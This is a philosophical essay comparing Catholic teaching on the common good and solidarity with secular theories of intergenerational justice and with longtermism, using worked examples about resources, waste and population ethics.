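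The remaining option is to secure a threshold, so that everyone who lives later can have a decent life. The best-known version is in the 1987 Brundtland report, where a United Nations commission defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Here too, the duty to each later person stays the same however many there are, although with a finite stock it becomes harder to fulfil as their number grows. Gosseries objects that a threshold permits too much, because a generation that inherited a rich and beautiful planet could leave a poor and ugly one as long as its successors could still meet their basic needs.

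The papal texts favour keeping the earth's living systems intact, with a decent life for everyone as the minimum. In paragraph 67 Francis asks people to preserve the earth's fruitfulness, which is its capacity to produce rather than a quantity of goods. In paragraph 22 he wants production to imitate ecosystems, where one creature's waste feeds another, and he asks people to limit their use of non-renewable resources "as much as possible" and to recycle them. For the minimum, he quotes the New Zealand bishops in paragraph 95, who accuse the richest fifth of the world of robbing poor nations and future generations of "what they need to survive". Benedict XVI set a higher minimum when he wrote of an earth that later people can worthily inhabit. Francis gives little support to the idea that lost nature can be freely replaced, since in paragraph 36 he calls the values lost with a destroyed species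 "incalculable".

This leaves the metal without an exact rule. If people recycle 90% of the metal after each use, each tonne provides ten tonnes of use in total (1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10), so each of the 16,000 generations could use 625 tonnes instead of 62.5. But the total is still finite, and "as much as possible" does not specify an amount. For minerals, it seems that a Catholic has to accept some form of replacement and judge it by whether later people can still live well.

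Agius goes further than the encyclical when he writes that we should pass on the earth's resources in "good and enhanced condition". A duty to improve whatever we receive would bring back the problem of the seeds. Gosseries argues that once just institutions are secure, a generation with a surplus should give it to its own worst-off members rather than to its successors. That conclusion is controversial, but it fits Francis's remark that today's poor cannot keep waiting.

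### Burke's partnership and the planetary trust

Edmund Burke, a politician who opposed the French Revolution, gave the most famous secular account of a bond between generations. In his *Reflections* of 1790, he described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. He thought its aims, which included science, art and virtue, took many generations to achieve, and he compared people who destroy their institutions to tenants who ruin an inheritance. Like Francis, he did not base the duty to future generations on total wellbeing.

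Burke, however, was defending a different inheritance, made up of a constitution, a culture and established property, including the lands that the revolutionaries had taken from the French Church. He used the image of inheritance to protect present owners, whereas *Laudato si'* uses it to give everyone else a claim against them. Burke also included the dead in the partnership, but Jefferson made his remark about usufruct to deny that the dead have any power over the earth.

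Weiss's version is much closer to Francis's. In *The Planetary Trust*, Weiss (1984) used the law of trusts to argue that each generation is both a trustee for later generations and a beneficiary. Under this trust, each generation must preserve the diversity of the earth's resources and pass on the planet in no worse condition than it received it. She developed the theory in her book *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989) and summarised it in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law* (2008).

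Her argument does not need God. She adapts an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. Weiss imagines a generation that does not know when in history it will live. Such a generation would want to receive the planet in at least as good a condition as any other generation does. The only way to guarantee this is for each generation to leave the planet no worse than it found it. Weiss divides this duty into three principles:

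- **Options:** each generation conserves the diversity of natural and cultural resources, so that later people can pursue their own values, which we cannot predict.
- **Quality:** each generation leaves an environment that is, on balance, as good as the one it received.
- **Access:** each generation gives its members fair access to what it has inherited, and conserves this access for later ones.

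The words "on balance" allow some losses if there are gains elsewhere, so Weiss can permit a generation to use some of the metal. She also says that the present generation need not make unreasonable sacrifices for needs that nobody can yet determine, and that we cannot expect people who cannot meet their own basic needs to fulfil duties to the future. On the whole, this is clearer guidance than anything in *Laudato si'*.

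Its foundation is less secure than its content. Real people know when they live, and someone could ask why they should care what an imaginary generation without that knowledge would choose. The best answer is that nobody deserves to be born early, so an arrangement is unfair if people accept it only because they came first. The thought experiment will help readers who already agree with this, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that coming first gives a generation a valid claim.

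Lawmakers have taken up the idea of a trust anyway. *Marshalling the Planetary Trust* reports that by 2021 at least 81 national constitutions had provisions on future generations. Bhutan's constitution makes every citizen a trustee of the country's natural resources, and India's 2019 mineral policy calls minerals a "shared inheritance". Weiss cites *Laudato si'* approvingly and now wants the trust to cover dangers from weapons, biotechnology and artificial intelligence as well as pollution.

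### Can people who do not exist own anything?

The philosopher Richard De George objected in 1981 that future generations do not exist now, so they cannot now have anything, including rights. One can agree with this and still hold that we can violate the rights they will have, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains. People who live in five hundred years will have interests that our actions today can damage, and rights that protect those interests. If poison we bury now harms a woman in 2526, the fact that she had no rights when we buried it does not excuse us.

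Rights plausibly protect important interests, whether or not their holders can exercise them. Some philosophers think instead that people have a right only if they can choose to enforce or waive it, which future people can never do against us. This view is less plausible because small children cannot do this either, and very few people conclude that nobody can violate a child's rights.

Trusts already protect property for people who do not yet exist, although ownership may seem harder to explain than other rights because property normally has an owner at every moment. A man can leave money in trust for unborn grandchildren, and a trustee who spends it before the first is born has still done wrong. On Francis's view, God always owns the earth, and later people need only a right to use it. Colombia's Supreme Court went further in a case about the Amazon, calling future generations owners of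 natural resources although they do not yet physically hold them. All these approaches depend on there being heirs, and they leave open whether the heirs must be specific people.

### Does an unrequested gift create a debt?

People usually acquire claims on one another through exchange or agreement. *Justice and Future Generations* points out that we can have neither with people whose lives never overlap with ours. Defenders of reciprocity try to solve this by including a third party, earlier generations, as Paul VI did when he called us their heirs. Gosseries calls this descending reciprocity and adds that we should pass on at least as much as we received.

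The obvious objection is that a gift creates no obligation. If a stranger washes your car without asking and then tells you to wash your neighbour's, you may refuse. Gosseries replies on behalf of reciprocity that someone who enjoys what earlier generations built and passes on nothing is like a passenger who rides a train without a ticket, taking advantage of everyone who paid.

That reply is somewhat persuasive for railways and universities, which earlier people worked hard to build. It is much less persuasive for the oceans, because nobody sacrificed anything to produce them. The first generation also received nothing from any predecessor, so it could have squandered everything without breaking the rule. And reciprocity is doubtful as a general account of justice. Gosseries asks us to consider a person with several severe disabilities from birth, who will never give back as much as society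 gives her. Most people think we owe her care as a matter of justice, and they do not base the amount on what she will contribute.

Francis avoids these difficulties because he does not argue from gratitude, but a secular reader still has to show that the natural world belongs to everyone rather than to no one.

Barry (1980), in *Do Countries Have Moral Obligations?*, offers an argument she could use. He points out that reciprocity cannot be the whole of justice, because it presupposes that people already have a right to what they exchange. If I steal your bicycle and sell it back to you at a fair price, I deserve no credit for the fair price. So people must have some rights that do not depend on anything they have done. It is hard to see how these rights could be unequal, since nothing anyone has done could justify giving one person more than another. Barry concludes that everyone has an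 equal claim to whatever nobody has a special claim to, and his main example is natural resources in the ground.

Barry was discussing rich and poor countries, and he proposed an international tax on resource extraction. The principle seems to apply equally well to generations, since being born before the oil runs out is a matter of luck, just as being born above an oilfield is.

To the objection that unowned things are free for anyone to take, Barry replies by asking what could count as taking possession before there was any convention about property. The usual answer is Locke's, that people come to own what they work on. But Locke began from the premise that God gave the earth to everyone in common, and he allowed people to take land only if they left "enough and as good" for others. Nobody can leave enough of a finite metal for an unlimited number of others. "First come, first served"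 is itself a rule, and people who arrive late are entitled to ask why they should accept it. Those who defend the rule therefore have at least as much to justify as those who say the earth belongs to everyone, though this does not prove that it does. For a reader who does not believe in God, Barry's principle is probably the best substitute for Locke's premise.

Barry is less sure that this argument applies to factories, roads and skills than to oil, because people made those things, and their makers may have had wishes about who should benefit. He still doubts that such wishes could give the present inhabitants of a rich country an absolute right to keep the benefits for themselves. But later generations have a weaker claim to things that people made, which would include algorithms and data.

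## The common good and solidarity: why the duty is not a sum

Barry's argument doesn't help much with peace, honest courts or a shared language, which are among the most valuable things a generation hands on. People made these, and nobody can hold a share in a language as they might in a mine. John Paul II wrote that what industry produces from raw materials must serve the good of all equally, so he would not let the makers keep everything. But for goods of this kind, Catholics mainly use the idea of the common good. That idea also has to explain why we shouldn't add up welfare, since paragraph 159 doesn't.

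### A sum of conditions

In *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), the Catholic bishops at the Second Vatican Council defined the common good as a sum of social conditions, not of welfare. "Sum" here means the complete set, as in "the sum of human knowledge". The Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace says these conditions include peace, the legal system, the environment, and services such as food, housing, education and basic health care. We can check whether a country has all of these, but we can't add them up because they have no common unit.

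The Pontifical Council denies that the common good is a sum of private goods, on the grounds that it is "indivisible". The Council adds that people must protect it together "with regard also to the future". Francis's successor, Leo XIV, repeats the denial in paragraphs 60 and 61 of *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical on artificial intelligence. He calls the common good a "plus", which suggests something beyond what each person has separately.

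If ten people share a cake and one of them gets none, the other nine get more. But if a town's judges treat everyone fairly except the members of one family, the other residents lose something too. They may still win their cases, but they can no longer rely on the judges to be just, only on not belonging to that family. A fair court is a good that all the residents hold together, so excluding one family takes away more than that family's share of it.

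Some items on the Pontifical Council's list are unlike the court. A city can neglect one district's water supply without making the water in the other districts any less clean. In *Christian Moral Principles*, the American moral theologian Germain Grisez treats roads, public property and shared natural resources as instruments of a common life. He thinks appeals to the common good are mainly demands for fairness in whatever a community does together. Justice of this kind can exist only between people, so it is indivisible. Calling a water supply an indivisible good is a claim about how the community ought to share the water.

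Catholic Moral Theology's *Catechism Commentary* compares the common good to winning in a team sport. Each player has private goals, such as staying fit or scoring runs, but these do not add up to a win, and nobody can win alone. The comparison illustrates well a goal that people can only reach together, but it does not show why nobody may be left out, because a team can often improve its chances by dropping its weakest player. Agius excludes this by defining the common good as an order in which every member of society can have an adequate quality of life.

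Catholics have gradually widened their idea of who the members are. According to Agius, they applied the common good to the nation until the 1960s, when growing interdependence led them to extend it to all nations, and in the late 1970s environmental problems led them to extend it to the whole human species over time. If later people are members, a generation that enjoys peace and plenty by ruining its successors is in the same position as the town with the unjust judges. But the townspeople have a selfish reason for concern, since the judges might turn on them next, while people alive today have no such reason to worry about conditions in 2300.

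### Solidarity as a fact, a principle and a virtue

In paragraph 38 of *Sollicitudo Rei Socialis*, John Paul II observes that many people feel personally affected by injustices in countries they will never visit. He takes this as a sign that they have begun to see their interdependence in moral terms, and he presents the virtue of solidarity as the right response to that interdependence. In paragraphs 73 to 75 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV likewise treats solidarity as a fact, a principle and a virtue.

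The fact that people depend on each other does not by itself establish a duty. A slave-owner and his slaves depend on each other, and so do a blackmailer and his victim. Solidarity as a principle is a standard for judging such relationships. John Paul II applies it to countries when he says that interdependence "must be transformed into solidarity" and asks for an international system based on the equality of all peoples. As a virtue, solidarity belongs to a person's character. A man who pays his taxes only because he fears prison may live under institutions that satisfy the principle, but he doesn't have the virtue.

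In the same paragraph, John Paul II describes the common good as "the good of all and of each individual". The words "of each individual" matter most for whether the common good is a sum. A government that makes its people richer overall by abandoning one region isn't acting for the good of each, even if it could claim to be acting for the good of all. It is reasonable to read the phrase as forbidding a community to leave any member without the conditions needed for a decent life. A strictly literal reading would forbid almost every public policy, since nearly every tax or new road leaves somebody slightly worse off.

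### Ten generations

Suppose that there will be exactly ten more generations of a billion people each, and that we can measure how well each person's life goes. A life at 50 is a good one. A life at 0 contains so much suffering that it is worth nothing to the person living it. In plan A, every generation lives at 50. In plan B, the first nine generations live at 60 by exhausting the soil and leaving their waste behind, and the tenth lives at 0. The totals are:

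Plan A: 10 × 1 billion × 50 = 500 billion

Plan B: (9 × 1 billion × 60) + (1 × 1 billion × 0) = 540 billion

According to the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more total welfare, so plan B is better by 40 billion. But the common good rules it out, because nine generations would gain extra comfort by depriving the tenth of everything that makes a decent life possible.

Under the total view, the gain each person needs to justify this shrinks as more generations benefit. If nine generations benefit, each person has to gain a little more than 5.5 points to make up for the 50 points that each person in the last generation loses. If ninety-nine benefit, just over half a point is enough, and if 999 benefit, about a twentieth of a point. As in the example of the headaches and the single death, enough small benefits outweigh a severe loss, but here they are spread over generations.

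A defender of the total view can point out that nine billion people would live noticeably better under plan B, and that their happiness is as real as anyone else's. He can add that plan B is unrealistic, because taking resources from people who will have almost nothing and giving them to people who already live well seldom increases total welfare. That is a good reason to expect few such cases, but it does not show that the total view gives the right answer when one arises.

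Some philosophers still add up welfare but give more weight to people who are badly off, a position called prioritarianism. One way to do this is to add up the square roots of people's welfare levels instead of the levels themselves. Plan A then scores 70.7 billion and plan B 69.7 billion, so plan A wins. But if the first nine generations could live at 62 instead of 60, plan B would score 70.9 billion and win. Under this weighting, the first nine generations need a larger gain to justify abandoning the tenth, but a large enough gain still justifies it.

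Contractualists would also reject plan B, because each person in the tenth generation has a complaint of 50 points and nobody else's complaint exceeds 10. On the Catholic view, the nine generations not only leave some individuals with strong complaints but also break up a community to which all ten belong.

A Catholic might object to the numbers themselves. Jaret and Pasquale, in *The Ethical, Legal, and Political Significance of Laudato Si’*, question whether "maximizing" human well-being is a coherent goal, given how many different things people value. It is hard to say how many points of friendship equal a point of health, but people make rough comparisons of this kind whenever they choose between a better-paid job and living near their parents, and governments make them when they divide a budget between schools and hospitals. Plan B also looks wrong even if the numbers are accurate, so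 the case against it should not depend on their being meaningless.

### When numbers should count

Refusing to add up harms can look just as bad. Suppose two stores of buried waste are cracking and there is time to repair only one. If neither is repaired, the first will poison ten people in the year 2400 and the second will poison ten thousand, each person equally badly. Almost everyone would repair the second, but someone who thought numbers never matter would have no reason to prefer it.

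If we can repair only one of the two stores, the Catholic view does not require us to choose by tossing a coin. Whichever we repair, the other will poison somebody, so we cannot decide by a rule against abandoning anyone. All the victims have the same kind of claim, and counting them is compatible with the idea of the common good. Catholics deny that a community's good is a total, but they can still accept that it is worse to fail ten thousand people than ten.

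In paragraph 184 of *Laudato si'*, Francis calls for a comparison of risks and benefits. He then lists questions to ask about any proposed project, including what it will cost and who will pay, and says that some of these questions must have higher priority. His example is water, which he calls a fundamental right on which other human rights depend, and he says this "overrides any other assessment of environmental impact".

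Francis's reasoning seems to have two stages. Suppose a mine would earn a region £50 million a year but use up the only water supply of a village of 300 people. Someone doing an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would put a price on the loss of the water, perhaps £5 million, and approve the mine. Francis would first ask whether the villagers would still have water. If the company could not guarantee them another supply, the profits would be irrelevant. If it could, people could then compare the remaining costs and benefits in the usual way.

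In paragraph 186 Francis says that if objective information suggests a project may cause serious and irreversible damage, the authorities should stop or change it even without conclusive proof. Its supporters must show that it will not cause such harm. An aggregator would instead multiply the possible damage by its probability and compare the result with the expected benefits. With a 1% chance of losing a million points, the project could go ahead if its expected benefits exceeded 10,000 points. Francis sets no such threshold, although he says in the next paragraph that he does not oppose every innovation.

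His other complaints about calculation challenge the total view less. In paragraph 190 he quotes a warning that financial calculations alone cannot protect the environment, and in paragraph 195 he criticises businesses that pay only a fraction of the costs they cause. Longtermists agree with both points, because they consider money a bad measure of welfare and count costs to future people in full. But they would disagree with him about the villagers' water if enough people gained enough from the mine.

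Giving priority to basic needs doesn't help when both sides have basic needs at stake. In paragraph 55 Francis gives the growing use of air conditioning as an example of harmful consumption. Jaret and Pasquale point out that thousands of people have died in recent heatwaves, and that near-universal air conditioning could have saved many of them. To generate the electricity, countries might need more nuclear power stations, which would bring a risk of accidents and more waste. Families and neighbours could take vulnerable people to cooling centres instead, but they might be overwhelmed. Jaret and Pasquale think an analysis of such cases may prove inconclusive. They may be right, but nobody can begin one without estimating how many people each policy would save and endanger.

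A Catholic also has to say when a generation counts as excluded. Suppose the tenth generation in plan B lives at 49 instead of 0. The total rises to 589 billion, and the last generation is only one point worse off than under plan A. It would be perverse to forbid this, and the common good doesn't require us to, because people at 49 still have good lives. But exclusion must begin somewhere between 49 and 0, and no Catholic text gives a number. The Second Vatican Council gave a list, which includes food, clothing, shelter, education, employment and the freedom to found a family. A list is more practical than a number because we can check whether people have shelter, but there will always be borderline cases.

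It is also unclear how much a generation must give up to keep a later one above the line. The Pontifical Council says that everyone must contribute to the common good "according to each one's possibilities", which limits the duty but doesn't specify the limit. The common good therefore leaves some hard cases to judgement, while the total view always gives an answer, at least in principle. This is a disadvantage, but a smaller one than having to endorse plan B.

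### Whether the whole may sacrifice its members

In paragraph 141 Francis writes that "the whole is greater than the part" to argue that one cannot study the environment separately from the economy, work and family life. That argument is sensible, but the phrase is alarming as a general rule of ethics. If the community matters more than its members, it might seem entitled to sacrifice some of them, which the common good was supposed to prevent.

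The objection becomes more serious when the whole includes future generations, because a government can then describe almost any cruelty as small compared with the benefits of a limitless future. In the early 1930s, Stalin's government exported grain while peasants starved, to help pay for factories that were supposed to give later generations a better life.

The Catholic tradition also provides a basis for this worry. Aristotle thought that individuals are related to society as parts to a whole, and that attaining the good of a community is greater and more godlike than attaining the good of one person. Aquinas used the same comparison to argue that a community may execute a dangerous criminal, just as a surgeon may cut off an infected limb.

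Grisez rejects the comparison and regrets that it entered Catholic thought through Aquinas. A surgeon may remove even a healthy organ to save the patient, because a part of the body has no moral standing of its own. Members of a society do, so nobody may kill them to benefit the rest, particularly if they are innocent. Grisez adds, in fairness, that Aquinas did not think people belong to political society in everything they are and have.

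Official teaching now supports Grisez's view. The Second Vatican Council called the human person the beginning, the subject and the goal of all social institutions, and applied to society Jesus's remark that the Sabbath was made for man. According to the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic belief, the common good presupposes respect for the person, and the authorities must respect fundamental rights when they act in the name of the common good. The Pontifical Council adds that governments must seek the good of all members of the community, including the minority. When Francis used the phrase about the whole and the part in his earlier letter *Evangelii Gaudium* (2013), he compared the whole to a polyhedron, a solid whose faces each keep their own shape.

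These texts answer the objection by making individual rights part of the common good, so that a government that violates them cannot be serving it. A sceptic might reply that the rights alone explain why Plan B would be wrong, since it violates those of the tenth generation, and that we don't need to mention the common good. This is partly right, but rights of this kind mostly limit what we may do to people, and a generation could respect them all while letting its courts and schools decay. The common good gives people a reason to maintain such institutions together, including for those who will need them later.

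Communities have to impose some burdens on their members. In paragraph 152 Francis accepts that a city may have to move people out of dangerous slums. He asks the city to tell them in advance, offer them a choice of decent housing and let them take part in the decision. This seems a reasonable model for burdens in general, because the people who move still belong to the community whose good the city is serving. Future people cannot take part in decisions that affect them, so somebody would have to speak for them.

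John Paul II expects far more than this from people who have the virtue of solidarity, including a readiness to die for others. His example is Maximilian Kolbe, a priest at Auschwitz who offered to die in place of a prisoner he did not know. Kolbe's act was admirable because he chose it. A camp official who had forced him to take the other man's place would have committed murder. Similarly, people alive today may decide to live very frugally for the sake of later generations, but this doesn't entitle a government to let some of them starve for the same purpose.

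### Solidarity with people who cannot respond

People usually speak of solidarity among those who can support each other. Miners at one pit strike for miners at another partly because they expect the same in return. John Paul II's account also includes some reciprocity. He writes in paragraph 39 that solidarity within a society is valid when its members "recognize one another as persons", and he asks weaker members to do what they can for the good of all rather than be passive. Agius says the common good comes into existence among "active, equal agents". Unborn people cannot recognise us, do anything for us or act with us as equals.

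A critic could therefore agree that we have duties to future people but deny that these are duties of solidarity. The distinction matters because, if only people who can respond to each other form a community, the tenth generation does not belong to ours, and we cannot object that plan B excludes some of the community's members.

Agius replies that the long chain of generations forms "one single community", in which each generation is a part related to all the others because they all use the same earth. Sharing the earth is not enough by itself to make them a community, since successive tenants of a flat share the same rooms without forming one. The image of a chain is more promising. A woman born in 1950 may know a grandson who lives until 2100, and he may know grandchildren who live well into the next century. At each link, care goes in both directions, because parents bring up children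 who later look after them. But these relationships connect us directly only with our near successors. Like the loan image, they don't explain what we owe to the people whom the buried waste will poison in five hundred years.

We also depend on later people to finish what we leave unfinished. Medical researchers often begin work that will take several lifetimes and will achieve much less if nobody continues it. But later people depend on us far more, because they will go hungry if we ruin the soil, whereas we lose part of the point of our work if they abandon our research.

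The *Catechism* gives a better reply in its section on human solidarity, which bases solidarity on people's common origin and their equality in rational nature. Neither requires any exchange. A newborn baby and a man in a coma cannot recognise anyone as a person, yet both are members of the community. Agius similarly says that society supports old and disabled people out of human solidarity, not as a reward for their contribution. John Paul II's remark about mutual recognition then makes most sense as a demand on people who are capable of it. People born in 2500 will have the same origin and nature as we do, so on this account they are members too.

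If sharing human nature is enough for solidarity, as this reply claims, solidarity becomes a very thin relationship. Longtermists also already agree that every human being counts, whenever he or she lives. They differ from defenders of solidarity about what counting involves. When welfare is added up, each person's welfare counts, but large enough gains for other people can outweigh all of it. A member of a community, however, has a claim not to be abandoned for the others' benefit. Later generations depend on much earlier ones, with almost no dependence in the other direction, but solidarity requires nothing in return, either as a principle or as a virtue.

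### Whether the common good is only a means

Catholic writers disagree about whether the common good is valuable in itself or only because it helps individuals flourish. The official definition suggests the second view, since it refers to conditions that allow people to reach their fulfilment. The Pontifical Council says the common good of society is "not an end in itself" and has value only in relation to people's ultimate ends and the common good of all creation.

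Johannes Messner, an Austrian social theorist, took roughly this view. Grisez reports that Messner considered the common good people achieve by cooperating to be only an aid to the fulfilment of individual persons, although he thought social order also had some value of its own. Grisez thinks this goes too far. He argues that the Council's wording need not reduce the common good to a means, because justice between people is a genuine human good that exists only in their relationship, not in each of them separately. He suspects that Messner and the French philosopher Jacques Maritain were reacting against totalitarian theories that treated people as cells of a larger body. He also suspects the influence of a religious individualism too concerned with each soul's private salvation.

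The dispute does not settle whether we may add up welfare, because Grisez could be right about justice and still have no reply to an aggregator. If courts and schools matter only for what they do for individuals, the aggregator can offer to measure what they do for each person and add up the results. If justice has a value of its own, that total leaves something out, but the aggregator could include justice in the calculation as one more valuable thing, and a large enough gain in welfare would then outweigh it.

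Conversely, the common good could be purely a means and still not be a sum of individual benefits. A fire escape is just a means, since people value it only as a way out of a burning building. It serves its purpose if everyone in the building can reach it. If the people on the top floor cannot, making the stairs wider and more comfortable for those below does not compensate. The fire escape has to be for each resident, and John Paul II described the common good in the same way.

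The disagreement matters more for cultures. Francis says in paragraph 145 that the disappearance of a culture can be as serious as that of a species, or even more so. Suppose the last speakers of a language gladly bring up their children in another one, and the children's lives go just as well. It is hard to say what anyone has lost if the common good is only a means to the fulfilment of individuals. But if it includes goods that exist only between people, later generations will not inherit something valuable.

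## The longtermist position: future lives counted in the total

Longtermists also want later generations to inherit fair courts and living languages, but most of them would judge these things by how much they improve the lives of everyone who will ever live. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the boldest version of the view, on which the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, meaning everything from about a hundred years from now. They compare humanity to a teenager choosing what to study, whose choice matters for how much fun she has this year but matters much more for the rest of her life. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) include the paper in *Essays on Longtermism*, alongside chapters by several critics.

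### Three premises

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) starts from the premise that, considered impartially, future people count for no less than people alive now, as The Minefield explains. On this view, a mother may still care more about her own child, but no one matters less because of when they were born. If we discounted welfare by even 1% a year, one death today would count as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now, or 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now, and the people whom the buried waste will poison would hardly matter. Greaves and MacAskill admit that their argument would fail with a modest discount of this kind, but very few moral philosophers defend one.

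Longtermists add that there may be a vast number of future people. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which is 10,000 centuries. If ten billion people live in each century, the total is

10,000 × 10 billion = 100 trillion,

or more than ten thousand future people for each person alive today. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper reaches the same figure from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years. Greaves and MacAskill also list much larger possibilities, some of which include "digital life", meaning conscious software:

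| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) |
| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

To calculate the expected number of future lives, one multiplies the number in each scenario by its probability and adds the results. The largest scenario usually accounts for nearly all of the total. Even a one-in-ten-thousand chance that biological humans will fill the Milky Way brings the expected number to at least 10³². Greaves and MacAskill consider 10²⁴ a reasonable minimum, but they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ so that the argument does not depend on space travel.

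The longtermist argument also requires that we can make a difference to all these people, but most effects of our actions fade or become unpredictable. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for "persistent states", conditions that last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Another would be the rule of a dictator who used an AI police force to prevent any rebellion and handed power to an AI system before he died. If we can change the probability that the world enters such a state, the effect of our action will not fade.

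### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Imagine that 100 trillion people will live if humanity avoids extinction in the near future, and that some project lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. In expectation, the project saves

100 trillion ÷ 1 billion = 100,000 lives.

Longtermists who maximise expected value treat a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 100 trillion people as equal to saving 100,000 people for certain, even though the first option will almost certainly save nobody.

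Greaves and MacAskill compare work on several risks with a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000. Their estimates of the lives that an extra $100 would save depend on how many future people one expects:

| Use of $100 | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
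| Detecting large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

With the most cautious population figure, only AI safety does better than bed nets, by a factor of 4,000. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. On these assumptions, $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, and $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. They acknowledge that no hard evidence supports these numbers. Christiano's estimates of the risk are far higher than 0.1%, which helps their case, but nobody has measured what a billion dollars can achieve. If the risk and the share of it prevented were both only 0.001%, $100 would save a thousandth of a life, less than it would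 save if spent on bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill think such low figures would be unreasonable.

The figure of 100 trillion lives also depends on humanity being fairly safe once it has survived the near future. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, counting both extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. If extinction were that likely in every later century too, people who survived this one could expect about six more centuries. With ten billion people in each, cutting this century's risk by one in a billion would save 60 lives instead of 100,000. David Thorstad, one of the editors of *Essays on Longtermism*, has pressed this objection. Ord replies that the danger is temporary, and that people could make themselves much safer if they got through it. He may be right, but the larger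 estimate then depends on a forecast that the risk will stay low for the rest of history.

Another worry is about letting tiny probabilities decide what we do. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. They reply that rules designed to avoid this result have strange consequences too. In a series of gambles where each is slightly less likely to succeed than the last but has a far larger prize, anyone who refuses the final gamble must at some point turn down an enormous increase in the prize because of a tiny drop in its probability.

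Greaves and MacAskill also point out that a society's chances of success are not so tiny. People wear cycle helmets against a risk of one in a million, and a billion dollars spent on AI safety might reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten times that. This reply works less well for an individual donor, who might change the risk by one in ten billion. They count this problem among the weakest points of their case, along with their cost estimates and our ignorance of what will help the far future. As an example of that ignorance, they observe that a medieval longtermist might have tried to spread Christianity by force.

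Even if the arithmetic is right, it applies to rather few decisions. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) note in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard argument concerns a small set of risks and choices.

### More people with worse lives

On the total view, a large number of extra people can make up for a low quality of life. The British philosopher Derek Parfit drew out what this implies in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Take the same scale as in plans A and B, on which a life at 0 is worth nothing, and compare two worlds:

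World A: 10 billion people × 80 = 800 billion

World Z: 1 trillion people × 1 = 1,000 billion

The total view ranks Z above A, although everyone in Z has a life barely worth living. Parfit later imagined such lives as containing little besides muzak and potatoes. However good the lives in A are, a large enough Z would still rank higher. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

Many longtermists answer that the conclusion is harder to avoid than it looks. If everyone in A rises from 80 to 81 and a trillion people who live at 1 are added, the total becomes 1,810 billion. The original people are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living, so it is hard to say that the world has become worse. If everyone is then put at 2, the total rises to 1.01 trillion × 2 = 2,020 billion, the average also rises, and inequality disappears. These two apparent improvements lead from A to a world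 much like Z.

Someone who believes in the common good would object to the second change because ten billion people fall from 81 to 2 so that a trillion others can each gain one point, which is the same kind of trade as plan B. A longtermist can reply that the argument ranks possible worlds and is not a recommendation to take anything from anybody. That is fair, but then the ranking does not settle what we ought to do.

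The alternatives to the total view have problems too. If only average welfare counts, adding a billion people at −40 to a world of a billion people at −50 is an improvement, because the average rises to −45, even though the newcomers live in agony. One could instead subtract a "critical level", say 10, from each person's welfare before adding up the total. Lives at 1 then make the world worse, so Z ranks below A. But adding ten million people at 2 counts as −80 million, whereas adding one million people at −50 counts as only −60 million, so it would be better to add the people in agony.

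In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists, including Greaves, MacAskill and Ord, published a joint statement arguing that a theory of population can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They have a point, since every known theory implies something hard to believe. Longtermists can add that they aim for a future that is both large and good, and do not face a choice between a smaller population with excellent lives and a vast one with lives barely worth living. Still, population size affects their practical advice. MacAskill wants future civilisation to "be big", and Boston Review's *The New Moral Mathematics* objects that this rests on contentious claims about the value of extra people.

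### Longtermism without the total view

Longtermists don't have to accept the total view. Greaves and MacAskill concede that many people don't think it is bad if happy people who might have existed never do, and that the case for preventing extinction is weaker on such views. They reply that a permanent tyranny would make people's lives worse without reducing the number of people. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, likewise distinguishes adding more people from improving life for a future population of roughly fixed size.

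Let 100 trillion people live in either case, at 50 under decent institutions or at 10 under a tyranny. Reducing the probability of the tyranny by one in a billion is then worth

100 trillion × 40 ÷ 1 billion = 4 million points,

and nobody has to decide whether extra people make the world better. This version avoids the repugnant conclusion. It does not avoid aggregation, however, because it still adds up very small expected gains for a very large number of people.

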